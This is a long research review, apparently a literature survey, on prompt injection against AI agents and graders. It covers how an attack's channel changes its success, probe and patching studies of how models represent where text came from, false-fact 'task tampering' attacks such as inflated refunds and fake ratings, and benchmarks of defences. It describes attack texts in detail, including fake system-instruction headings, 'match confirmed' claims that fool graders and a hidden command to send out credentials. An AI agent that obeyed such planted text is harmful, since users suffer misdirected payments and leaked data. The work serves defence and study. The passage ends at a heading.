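In the description example, the user already wants to send an email, and the attacker only has to change the address. In the result example, the user wants a summary of their latest email, where the attacker has put a conspicuous "SYSTEM INSTRUCTION" heading and an order to abandon the summary and send the data to a stranger. The second attack requires a much more unusual action, so it would probably fail more often wherever it appeared. An attack in a tool result also counts as a failure if the model never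 calls the tool that returns it, whereas the model sees a tool's description from the start.

A fairer test would put the same sentence about the recipient's address first in the email tool's description and then in the result of a contacts search.

In a control that comes closer to this, Syed and Yasaei showed models the malicious descriptions as catalogue text for tools they couldn't call, while keeping a legitimate tool available. Attack success fell from 53.3% to 25.5% for the agent-native models and from 46.1% to 26.3% for the others. Location therefore matters, since the command lost about half its effect when it no longer belonged to a usable tool, but this control doesn't show how effective the same text would be in a tool result.

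### A pasted email and a retrieved one

The 24 attacks in tool results also include the closest comparison between user messages and tool results. In the tool version of the summary example, the model calls an email tool and receives the malicious email. In the user version, the user pastes the same email into the message and asks for a summary. In both versions, the command in the email has the same author, and the user hasn't asked the model to follow it.

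Across the ten models, the commands succeeded in 34.7% of runs when they arrived in the user message and 11.7% when they arrived in a tool result. All ten models had a lower rate for tool results, though for Llama 3.3 70B the difference was small enough to be noise. Some of the gap may come from runs in which the model never opened the email.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a command in an email should have no more authority when a user pastes the email than when a tool retrieves it, but these models obeyed the command about three times as often when the email was pasted. They seem to have given the pasted email some of the user's authority because it arrived in the user's message.

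Success rates depend heavily on how realistic the attacks are. Syed and Yasaei also tested their models on 379 attacks from MCPTox, a benchmark that places malicious descriptions among real tools. These attacks succeeded 1.8% to 20.8% of the time, compared with 16% to 73% for their own attacks on tool descriptions. The models ranked in roughly the same order on both sets (rank correlation 0.62), but ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The attacks were also fixed in advance, while a real attacker could revise a command after seeing it fail.

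### Putting untrusted text in mock tool results

If models obey tool results less than user messages, a developer might protect a model by moving untrusted text into a tool result. Gros and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, expected this to work and tested it on models that grade other models' answers. These graders must read text that someone may have written to manipulate them.

In the usual layout, the developer puts the question and the answer to be graded in the user message. In the mock-tool layout, the developer adds a fake call to a tool named "get_candidate_response", followed by a tool result that contains the answer. The conversation then looks as if the grader had called the tool, although it did not.

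Gros and Gleave tested seven models on three grading tasks: marking a maths answer correct or incorrect, scoring an answer from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two answers. In each search for an attack, another model wrote a text to submit in place of a real answer, was given how often the text fooled the grader on 20 questions, and revised it, for seven rounds. Three attacker models each ran six searches against every layout. Gros and Gleave then tested the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

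For each model and task, the researchers made three comparisons between the mock-tool layout and an ordinary one, with and without a warning about untrusted text. They left out three of the 63 comparisons because Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote its scores in a format that the software couldn't read. Of the remaining 60, the mock tool result made attacks more successful in 29 and less successful in one. The other 30 were inconclusive.

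The effect was clearest in maths grading, where 17 of 21 comparisons went against the mock tool. The table shows the average attack success rate for three of the models on that task:

| Where the untrusted answer appears | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message, with the grading instructions | 28% | 58% | 48% |
| User message, instructions in the system message | 43% | 66% | 26% |
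| Mock tool result | 60% | 91% | 53% |
| User message, with a warning | 2% | 36% | 34% |
| Mock tool result, with a warning | 63% | 28% | 15% |

The graders marked at least 99.5% of ordinary, honest maths answers correctly in every layout, so the mock tool didn't simply confuse them.

The results on the other tasks were weaker. When models chose between two answers, most attacks failed in every layout, perhaps because the attacker didn't know whether its text would appear as the first answer or the second. In the test with scores from 1 to 10, the software recorded the first score in the grader's reply, even if the grader was only quoting the attack. Gros and Gleave repeated the search using the last score instead. Attacks then succeeded much less often overall, but the mock tool raised the rate in 11 of 18 comparisons. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from about 1% to 21%.

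### Warnings and reasoning

The warning told graders that the answer might contain adversarial text and that they should not follow any instructions in it. For GPT-5.4, it cut attack success from 43% to 2% in the user message. It made no clear difference in the mock-tool layout, even though the developer had added a second warning to the tool's description. Gros and Gleave suggest that the model's trust in tool results outweighed the warnings.

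Other models don't fit this explanation. The warnings cut attack success in the mock-tool layout from 91% to 28% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 53% to 15% for Gemma 4. Gemma's result with the warnings is also the only comparison where the mock tool helped. A few sentences can sometimes overcome whatever makes these models vulnerable to text in a tool result. But across all the tasks, adding warnings clearly helped in only seven of 42 cases and clearly hurt in three.

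Reasoning before answering may help more. Gros and Gleave took the attacks they had found against GPT-5.4 mini in maths grading and ran them again with the model's reasoning set to medium:

| Layout | Default setting | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| User message | 70.9% | 24.8% |
| Mock tool result | 97.0% | 27.1% |
| User message, with a warning | 64.8% | 10.5% |
| Mock tool result, with a warning | 94.4% | 8.1% |

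With reasoning, the two channels became about equally safe. But the attacker had developed these texts against the model without reasoning, and a new search might find attacks that work better. The test covered only one model and one task.

### Why mock tool results might make attacks easier

Many of the successful attacks on maths grading repeated the desired verdict and then gave a reason to accept it. Some claimed that a check had already taken place, with phrases such as "match confirmed" or "auto-validated". Others gave orders, such as "you must output". Gros and Gleave speculate that models learn in training to regard tools as a source of truth. If so, a claim of prior verification would be more convincing in a tool result than in a user message.

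The experiment does not rule out simpler explanations. In the maths test, the ordinary layouts end with a sentence asking the model to evaluate the answer, while the mock-tool layout ends with the attacker's text. Text immediately before the model's verdict might have more influence whatever its role. The mock-tool layout also separates the answer from the question and includes an instruction not to call any tools.

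The attacker searched separately for the best text against each layout, so the attacks differ between layouts. This is a sensible way to compare defences, since a real attacker would adapt too. The rates therefore measure how easily an attacker could find a text that works in each layout, not how one fixed text performs in both.

The results still give developers a reason to be careful with Anthropic's advice to keep third-party content in tool results. That advice addresses commands that agents might read, but an attacker can defeat a grader by persuading it that an answer is correct.

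### Two kinds of trust in the same channel

The distinction between factual trust and instruction authority could reconcile these findings. Instruction hierarchy training teaches models to disregard commands in tool results, which would explain why commands in retrieved emails succeeded less often than commands in pasted ones. An older experiment that Gros and Gleave cite is consistent with this explanation. With untrusted text placed in a dummy tool's output, a simple order to ignore previous instructions succeeded against GPT-4o mini only 1% of the time.

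Hierarchy training does little against the claim "match confirmed", because a grader that treats it as true will give the verdict the attacker wants without following any instruction. If models treat tool results as accurate, putting the claim in one could make it more effective, even though putting a command there makes the command less effective.

This account remains a conjecture for the grading experiments, because Gros and Gleave did not test claims and commands separately, and some attacks may have worked through both. The other studies also do not show that the tool channel makes every fact more convincing. Yang and colleagues found no average increase for search results or summaries. They found a large increase only for code, where the versions differed in several other ways. Perhaps the tool channel makes a claim more convincing only when the claim resembles the output of a reliable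 program, such as a sum or an automatic check. That would fit both experiments, but neither tested it.

The studies of commands and of grading also share no models. Syed and Yasaei used open-weight models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, while the graders included newer commercial models. A difference in results could therefore come from the models rather than from the difference between facts and commands.

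An experiment based on the invoice case would settle more of this. The office manager's agent would receive Northfield's email either from the email tool or pasted into the manager's message. In each channel, one version of the email would give a false amount of $4,800 and another would order a payment to Mallory. Every model would receive all four versions, with the same tools, email position and request from the manager. If the account is right, moving the email from the manager's message to the tool would make the agent less likely to pay Mallory, but no less likely to pay $4,800. Two more versions, one in each channel, could present the false amount as the output of an accounting program, to test whether using the tool channel increases trust in a calculation more than trust in a supplier's claim.

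## How models internally represent where text came from

When a model obeys a command in a tool result, it may have represented the command as coming from the user, or it may have correctly represented it as coming from a tool and followed it anyway. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so researchers try to tell them apart by studying open-weight models, whose internal calculations they can record and change.

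### Reading a model's state with a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a state, a list of typically several thousand numbers that later layers use to predict what comes next. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read one fact from a state, such as whether the token belongs to a user message. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

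p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b).

The h's are the numbers in the state, the w's and b are values the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers train the probe on some states and test it on others, without changing the language model.

A successful probe shows that the state contains the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have picked up something irrelevant. Syed and Yasaei trained probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. When they made the harmless prompts by deleting the malicious instruction, the probes reached 100% accuracy on length alone. When they replaced the malicious instruction with a harmless one of equal length, accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B was between 87% and 99%.

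### Text that sounds like a user

A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn the style of each role and ignore the role markers, because users mostly write questions and requests while tools mostly return data. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues avoided this by putting each of 250 passages of web text inside the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the separate role in which some models write their reasoning. The passage was the same each time, so the probe could learn only from the effect of the markers. For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the user probability "Userness" and the tool probability "Toolness".

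They then applied the probes to messages that people had written to chatbots, placing the messages first inside user markers and then inside tool markers. The second version resembles an injection because the tool result contains text that sounds like a user wrote it.

| Model | Userness, user markers | Userness, tool markers | Toolness, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
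| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by only 3 to 12 points inside tool markers. It would have dropped to almost zero if the markers determined how the models represented the text. Text that the models had written as assistants kept its role even more firmly, registering as 85% to 98% assistant inside tool markers.

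The position of text also affects how a model represents its source. In GPT-OSS 20B, unmarked text at the start of a conversation registered almost entirely as system text, while a real system message placed 100 tokens in registered as only about 5% system. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found a related effect in behaviour. They put the same policy at the start of a conversation, either in the system or developer message or as labelled text in a user message. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, all 14 models they tested followed the policy over conflicting instructions less often when it was in the system or developer message.

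Ye and colleagues trained a probe on neutral web text to find the directions in which markers move a model's state. A user's style evidently moves the state a long way in those directions too. They conclude that models encode style and markers as the same signal, so the failure is one of perception. The probe results don't establish this, because the model could also keep a record of the true marker elsewhere in its state, where this probe would miss it. A second probe, trained on text whose style and markers conflict, could check whether the true marker is still recoverable.

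### Predicting which attacks succeed

Ye and colleagues also tested whether Userness predicts an agent's behaviour. They asked an agent built on GPT-OSS 20B to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. They kept the command the same but framed it in 212 different ways. In some framings they labelled the text as coming from a user or a tool, in some they imitated the message formats of other models, and in some they indicated no role.

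The Userness scores cover only the command, not the framing or the rest of the page. Over 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that attributed the command to a user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

The Userness score also predicted success among framings that claimed the same role. In a regression that controlled for role, a 10-percentage-point increase in the score was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. A related attack, which passes off outside text as the model's own reasoning, succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models.

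The agent trials used one model, one command and ten web pages. They also show only a correlation, because Ye and colleagues changed the text around the command rather than the model's internal state. A framing that makes a command look like the user's may also make it seem more relevant to the task, which might be why the agent obeys. High Userness also isn't enough by itself, since 30% of attacks in the top group failed.

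### Swapping states between prompts

Activation patching changes a model's internal state directly to test whether that state affects the output. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its state at a chosen layer and token. They then run it on a second prompt, replace the state at the same point with the saved one, and run the remaining layers. If the output moves towards what the first prompt produced, the saved state contained something that affects the output.

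Syed and Yasaei did this with Llama 3.3 70B, which had obeyed commands in the tool channel much less than those in user messages, and with GPT-OSS 120B, which had obeyed them somewhat more. They used their 50 attacks on tool descriptions, each paired with a harmless prompt of the same length, and swapped the state of the last token. For Llama, they measured

shift = cos(p, p_malicious) − cos(p, p_harmless),

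where p is the set of probabilities for the next token after the swap, and the other two are the probabilities that each prompt produces normally. The cosine is 1 when two sets of probabilities match, so a positive shift means that the output has moved closer to that of the malicious prompt.

Putting the malicious state into the harmless prompt shifted the output by about −0.09 at layer 16 of 80, had no clear effect at layer 32, and shifted it by +0.095 at layers 48 and 64. The opposite swap at layers 48 and 64 moved the output towards the harmless prompt's by nearly as much.

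In 44 of the 50 Llama cases, however, the two prompts led to the same first token, so there was no change to observe. In the other six, swapping in the malicious state produced the malicious first token five times at each of the two later layers, and the opposite swap restored the harmless token all six times. These results are consistent but come from very few cases, and the first token may be a poor indicator of whether the model will carry out the command.

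In GPT-OSS 120B, the swap reproduced 8% of the difference between the two outputs at the first layer, 28% two-fifths of the way through the network, 67% about three-fifths of the way through, and 100% at the last layer. The steep rise in the middle is more informative than the final figure, which is expected because the model chooses the next token from the last layer's state.

These swaps show roughly where a malicious instruction starts to affect the output, but not where the model represents the channel, because each swap exchanged malicious content for harmless content, not a user message for a tool description. Syed and Yasaei also left out attacks in tool results, so the experiment can't explain why those attacks succeeded less often than ones in tool descriptions.

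In Llama, a probe that Syed and Yasaei trained to spot malicious user messages was only 50% to 59% accurate on tool descriptions, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on tool descriptions were 55% to 80% accurate on user messages. They infer that the model encodes the threat in a form too complicated for a linear probe. But linear probes worked well within each channel, so a simpler explanation is that each channel has its own signal, which could reflect differences in how people write messages and tool descriptions.

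### Mistaken source or misjudged authority

Suppose an email from Northfield, a supplier, contains an order to pay Mallory, and an agent obeys it. The agent may have represented the order as coming from the manager, or it may have represented the order as part of a supplier's email and still treated it as something to carry out. Clearer signals of where text came from should help with the first problem but do little for the second.

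Some evidence for misjudged authority comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents do office and banking tasks while attackers plant commands in the data. In eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were not in their training data. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random tool result with an injection above a random one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

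The signal remained when another model rewrote attacks until they succeeded, with probes scoring 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma 4 31B. Dong and colleagues describe the attacks' success despite this signal as a gap between knowledge and action.

"Knowledge" may be too strong a word, because a high probe score doesn't rule out that the model has mistaken the source of the text. A tool result containing a passage that the model mistakes for the user's would also produce an unusual state that a probe could detect. The Qwen3-8B probe also worked about as well on other agents' conversations as those agents' own probes did, so it may respond to features of the text that any model would pick up. In some models, the probe's score tracked how strongly the model favoured the statement that there was a risk of injection, while in others it tracked less direct cues.

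Studies of conflicts between system and user instructions report similar results. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. A probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction based on the type of conflict and its wording. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) likewise found that models detected these conflicts internally but did not resolve them consistently. Predicting which instruction a model will follow is different from detecting which one has authority, so these results only show that a model can represent a conflict and still follow the wrong instruction.

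A direction that separates outcomes well can also have little effect on behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's state while it writes. In a smaller test of four conflicts, steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system message only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Steering with the average of four separate probes raised it to 53.0%.

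Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, came closer to testing the two accounts of injection. They gave models the same command in two kinds of user message, one asking the model to carry it out and one asking it to summarise a note containing it. Half the commands were in quotation marks. Probes could tell commands to carry out from commands to summarise, with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the quotation marks pointed to the opposite answer from the one they had indicated in training. Yu and colleagues then calculated a direction from the two average states:

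d = (μ_instruction − μ_data) / ‖μ_instruction − μ_data‖.

Without further training, this direction also distinguished AgentDojo runs where an injection had succeeded from runs where it had failed, with an AUROC of up to 0.835. But reducing the state's component along the direction hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate went from 32.5% to 31.6%, about the same as with a random direction. Edits using directions calculated from successful and failed attacks did lower the success rate, so other edits could change the models' behaviour.

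This is a reason for caution about Ye and colleagues' rise from 2% to 70%, since a signal can predict hijacking without causing it. But the two teams measured different things, as Yu and colleagues compared two kinds of user message and Ye and colleagues compared role markers. Yu and colleagues' direction also seems to contain more than the difference between instructions and data. They took pairs of ordinary requests, one about the weather and one for a calculation, and swapped only the part of the model's internal state along this direction. Although both requests were instructions, the swap at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B changed which tool the model chose in 96 of 100 pairs.

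A better test would use user and tool markers to find a direction in the model's internal state that separates the two sources, then shift the state along it for injected commands without changing their text. If models follow these commands because they represent them as user text, shifting the state towards "tool" should stop them, and shifting it towards "user" should make them follow commands they would otherwise have ignored. If models represent the source correctly but give tool text too much authority, they should keep following the commands even after the shift towards "tool". The test should also check that the model still uses correct facts from its tools, because an edit that made it ignore every tool result would stop the attacks too.

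Unedited attacks would also provide evidence. If the probe was reliable and showed that the model represented the command as tool text in many successful attacks, mistaking the source couldn't explain those successes. The same model could have both problems, following some commands because it mistakes their source and others because it misjudges their authority.

### Believing a correctly identified source

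Neither account explains why an agent would pay a false bill of $4,800. The agent can correctly represent the figure as part of a supplier's email, and the figure isn't a command, so the agent can't misjudge its authority. If training has taught the agent that tools are usually accurate, correctly identifying the source could make it more likely to accept the error.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found a similar effect with sources named in the prompt. A note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. For comparison, they attributed the same wrong answers to a user who claimed to be an expert.

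They then looked for a direction associated with each attribution and removed it from the state:

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

where h is the state and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The table shows how much each removal changed the models' acceptance of wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Attributed to source | Attributed to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
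| | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are therefore at least partly separate in these three models. A fourth, OLMo 2, didn't show a clear separation. Kumar and Chopra also shifted the internal state of the same three models from the source attribution towards the user attribution, without changing the prompt. This removed 55% to 61% of the difference between the two attributions in how strongly the models favoured the wrong answer.

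In these experiments, representing the source as the prompt described it made the models more likely to be wrong. However, the prompts named their sources in a sentence, and no agent called a live tool. Removing the source direction also reduced errors by about 20 to 31 points when the false endorsement appeared in a block presented as a retrieved document. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models still made good use of correct sources after the removal.

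### Wrong numbers or odd numbers

Some models' internal states differ between wrong and correct tool results, even when the model accepts both. Yang and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of three models in the code test, taken just after the first result and before the model wrote more. They included only runs where the model accepted the executor's number, right or wrong. The probes separated wrong results from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B.

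The probes may have detected that the models noticed the errors, or they may have detected only odd-looking numbers. The wrong results included reversed signs and values up to 101 times too large or too small. Even a modest change could add telltale digits. Numbers with one decimal place have a sum with at most one, but multiplying that sum by an arbitrary factor usually produces more unless the software rounds the result. The mix of problems also differed between the correct and wrong results, because models accepted wrong logarithms much more often than wrong sums. That difference alone couldn't produce nearly perfect scores, since the correct results included logarithms too.

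A stricter test would use the same number as the right answer to one problem and the wrong answer to another. For example, 8.456 is wrong for the base-2.5 logarithm of 637.1 but right for the base-2.5 logarithm of about 2,317. To tell the two cases apart, a probe would need a signal that depends on both the number and the problem. Some models can make this comparison, since the two Qwen reasoning models often wrote down the correct number before adopting the wrong one.

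Yang and colleagues also tried steering. They calculated the average difference between states after wrong and correct results, then added it at several strengths while the model worked on 100 new problems. If this difference represents an error, adding it should make models more sceptical. The first two columns of results are for plausible errors.

| Model | Strength | Adopted the error | Answered correctly anyway | Accuracy with correct results |
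|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| | +0.5 | 40% | 18% | 99% |
| | +1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| | +0.5 | 29% | 7% | 95% |
| | +1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| | +0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| | +0.5 | 39% | 28% | 96% |
| | +1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |

A small push along the direction helped Qwen, and a small push the opposite way raised its adoption rate to 86%. This suggests that the direction affects whether Qwen accepts a result. With a full-strength push, though, Qwen could barely answer even when the tool was right.

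Steering did not make the other models better at judging whether tool results were correct. At full strength, GPT-OSS-20B adopted tool results less often because the share of its runs without a usable answer rose from 23% to 41%. Gemma gave fewer correct answers when Yang and colleagues added the direction. When they subtracted it at a strength of 0.5, Gemma's accuracy on runs with wrong tool results rose from 17% to 36%, the opposite of what should happen if the direction signals an error. They steered at different layers from the ones they had probed, so steering at other layers might work better.

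## Attacks that plant false facts instead of instructions

An agent that ignores every command in a tool result still has to use the facts there, and an attacker can supply false ones. The office manager's request doesn't specify the amount of Northfield's invoice, so the agent takes it from the text it reads, and whoever writes that text can change the payment.

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) illustrates this with a user who wants noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant is rated 4.5 and the attacker's is rated 3.9, but each restaurant writes its own descriptive tags. If the attacker's tags tell the agent to buy there, a guardrail that reviews each action can trace the purchase to that command and block it. If the tags instead claim a platform rating of 4.9, the agent concludes that the attacker's restaurant is the best and orders from it. The guardrail approves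 the order because the user asked for the highest-rated restaurant.

Training a model to ignore commands gives only partial protection. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) attacked models that were classifying emails, comments and reviews. They added false criteria to the text, such as a narrower definition of spam, followed by reasoning that applied the criteria and reached the wrong label. The added text contained no command to change the task or give a particular label. The table compares this attack with the best of six command attacks on models trained with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods for resisting injected commands. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct label to a wrong one.

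| Task | StruQ: false criteria | StruQ: best command | SecAlign: false criteria | SecAlign: best command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 47.3% | 18.1% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Negative reviews | 56.1% | 11.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Spam | 58.9% | 39.6% | 55.3% | 84.8% |

False criteria worked better than commands in all three StruQ tests, but in only one of the three SecAlign tests. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B extra instructions, such as to answer in a certain format. The model followed these instructions almost as reliably under the false criteria as without an attack, but command attacks made it ignore them more than half the time. With false criteria, it still did the user's task, but by the attacker's criteria. These models only sorted text, so the experiment doesn't show how often false claims would change an agent's actions.

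### Six routes to the same wrong refund

Zhang and colleagues, a team at Amazon, built a benchmark to measure this in agents. They call the attacks task tampering, because the attacker corrupts a decision within the user's task instead of substituting another task. In their refund dispute, the buyer claims $1,074.99, which is $175 more than the order record authorises. The buyer can argue for the higher figure in six ways, each aimed at a different belief:

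| Target | What the agent would come to believe |
|---|---|
| Objective | Its goal is to refund $1,074.99 |
| Rule | Policy adds the $175 repair cost to refunds for damaged items |
| Consequence | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback, a forced reversal of the payment |
| Available action | The system can't process a smaller refund |
| Interpretation | The $899.99 in the record leaves out a repair allowance |
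| State | The authorised total is $1,074.99 |

The list is based on a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, in which an agent chooses an action using its beliefs about its goal, the rule that applies, the effects of each action, the available actions, the meaning of its observations and the current state of the world. A false belief about any of these can lead to the same choice. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that a language model stores the six beliefs separately.

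Attacks on the objective or the rule tend to read as requests, while attacks on the state or a consequence tend to read as claims. All six attacks lead the agent to call the refund tool, which it needs for the task anyway, with a wrong number in one field. The order record still shows $899.99, and the user has told the agent to go by that record. An agent that pays $1,074.99 could therefore have used the record to reject the claim, unlike the agents in Yang and colleagues' search test, where every result supported the wrong answer.

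### How often the attacks succeeded

The benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated environments. In 28, a company's office assistant handles material from vendors, partners and clients. In 31, a bot helps maintain an open-source software project, and in the other 31, an agent settles marketplace disputes. The attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or buyer, who plants text in a place they normally control without knowing exactly what the user will ask.

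Only the planted text changes within each case. Zhang and colleagues used up to three texts for each target, which gave 1,343 attacks, and added 90 that combined several targets. To score an attack, software checks the agent's tool calls for the harmful result, and a language model judges any free text.

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models. The rate was 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 17.4% for Kimi K2.5, 12.9% for GLM-5 and 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The attacks succeeded about half as often against Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, as against Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, so the rates may be too high for current models.

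False rules succeeded most often, at 21.2%, compared with 15.0% for attacks on the objective. False claims about the available actions and the current state also succeeded more often than attacks on the objective, but those differences could be noise. The averages cover different cases because not every target made sense in every case. In the 37 cases that included all six targets, attacks on the objective succeeded least often (9.4%) and attacks on the state most often (21.8%).

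The results also depended on where the harm appeared. When the attacker wanted a particular value or choice, such as an amount or a recipient, attacks on the state succeeded 23.3% of the time and attacks on the objective 9.4%. When the attacker wanted the agent to write something harmful in a message or note, the rates were 12.7% for the state and 22.9% for the objective. The rise for attacks on the objective is clear, but the drop for attacks on the state could be noise. This suggests that for payments, a false fact is more dangerous than an instruction.

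One dispute concerned a camera that, by the buyer's measurements, took about 8 frames per second instead of the advertised 20. The platform's policy treated such measurements as objective evidence, and the seller stood to lose $2,799.99. None of the five models denied the refund when the seller's text directed the agent to do so, but three did when the text described a service-centre test that had found no fault. The dispute had supposedly prompted the test, but the buyer opened it two days after the test finished, so a careful reader could have caught the lie. Most attacks in this case failed, with 8 successes in 60 runs that used a single target.

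Agents were also less likely to identify false facts as manipulation. Zhang and colleagues had another model read transcripts from GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Sonnet openly rejected an attack on its objective, it identified the text as manipulation 69.2% of the time, compared with 43.4% across all targets. Both models identified manipulation least often when the attack targeted the interpretation or the state.

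### What the defences missed

Zhang and colleagues adapted seven defences to their benchmark. Spotlighting marks text from tools, and Sandwich repeats the user's request after each tool result. DRIFT's isolator removes text it detects as an injection, and full DRIFT also checks actions against a plan. Progent restricts tool calls with a policy. CaMeL tracks where each value came from, and ARGUS allows an action only if unflagged text supports it.

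The table shows attack success rates, averaged across the five models. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | All attacks | Objective | Rule | Consequence | Action | Interpretation | State | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 21.2% | 13.7% | 19.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.7% | 19.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
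| Sandwich | 10.4% | 6.3% | 10.9% | 7.9% | 12.7% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT isolator | 6.6% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | 7.0% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 8.1% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% | 12.3% | 78.9% |

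Of the defences that left agents able to do their work, the DRIFT isolator gave the best protection, but it was less effective against attacks on the interpretation or state than against those on the objective. With it in place, 2.4% of attacks on the objective succeeded, compared with 9.5% of those on the interpretation and 12.1% of those on the state. With GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the objective but only 26% to 34% of those on the interpretation or state, probably because a sentence giving an authorised total looks much like the rest of a dispute file. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues reworded the attacks to evade a separate detector, so it doesn't depend on a few particular phrases.

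Progent's 15.4% is so close to the undefended 17.0% that the difference could be noise, and agents using it completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Its policy restricts which tools an agent can call and with what values, but a tampered refund uses the right tool, and the correct amount often isn't known until the agent reads the record. In the transcripts from GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5, Progent blocked 8 of 116 harmful calls. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed only because the agents didn't do the work.

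ARGUS did better in its developers' own test, where it reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8% while agents still completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *ARGUS*). The attacks included false conditions and false evidence, but also additional actions, such as a second payment to another account, requested in a note in an electricity bill. An extra payment should be easier to catch than a wrong amount in the payment the user requested. The two tests also used different models and versions of the defence, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the difference in attacks.

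A system message that named the authoritative sources in each environment also helped. It reduced average attack success to 8.9%, and agents completed 99.3% of ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that the benefit may be smaller elsewhere, because the message gives the model the principle they used to construct the cases.

Kariyappa and colleagues use a similar principle in PIPES, a filter that checks each part of a tool result for content its source isn't entitled to provide. For example, a restaurant's tags may describe its food but not its platform rating. They tested the filter against an attacker model that had ten attempts at each case and could read the agent's reasoning and the filter's verdicts. The average attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 2.3% for Gemma 4 31B and from 21.6% to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, with no loss of average performance on ordinary tasks.

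Luna is newer than the models in the Amazon benchmark. Without a defence, 33% to 39% of attacks on it succeeded in the three sets of tasks based on consumer services such as food delivery. The scoring depended only on the agent's actions, so it doesn't show how many successes came from false claims rather than commands.

PIPES checks whether a source has the authority to supply a value, but not whether the value is true. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value can pass if it comes from the expected source, is the kind of information expected there, and doesn't conflict with a more trusted source. Northfield's false bill for $4,800 would pass unless the agent had also seen a more trusted record that contradicted it, such as a purchase order.

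### Deciding who has authority

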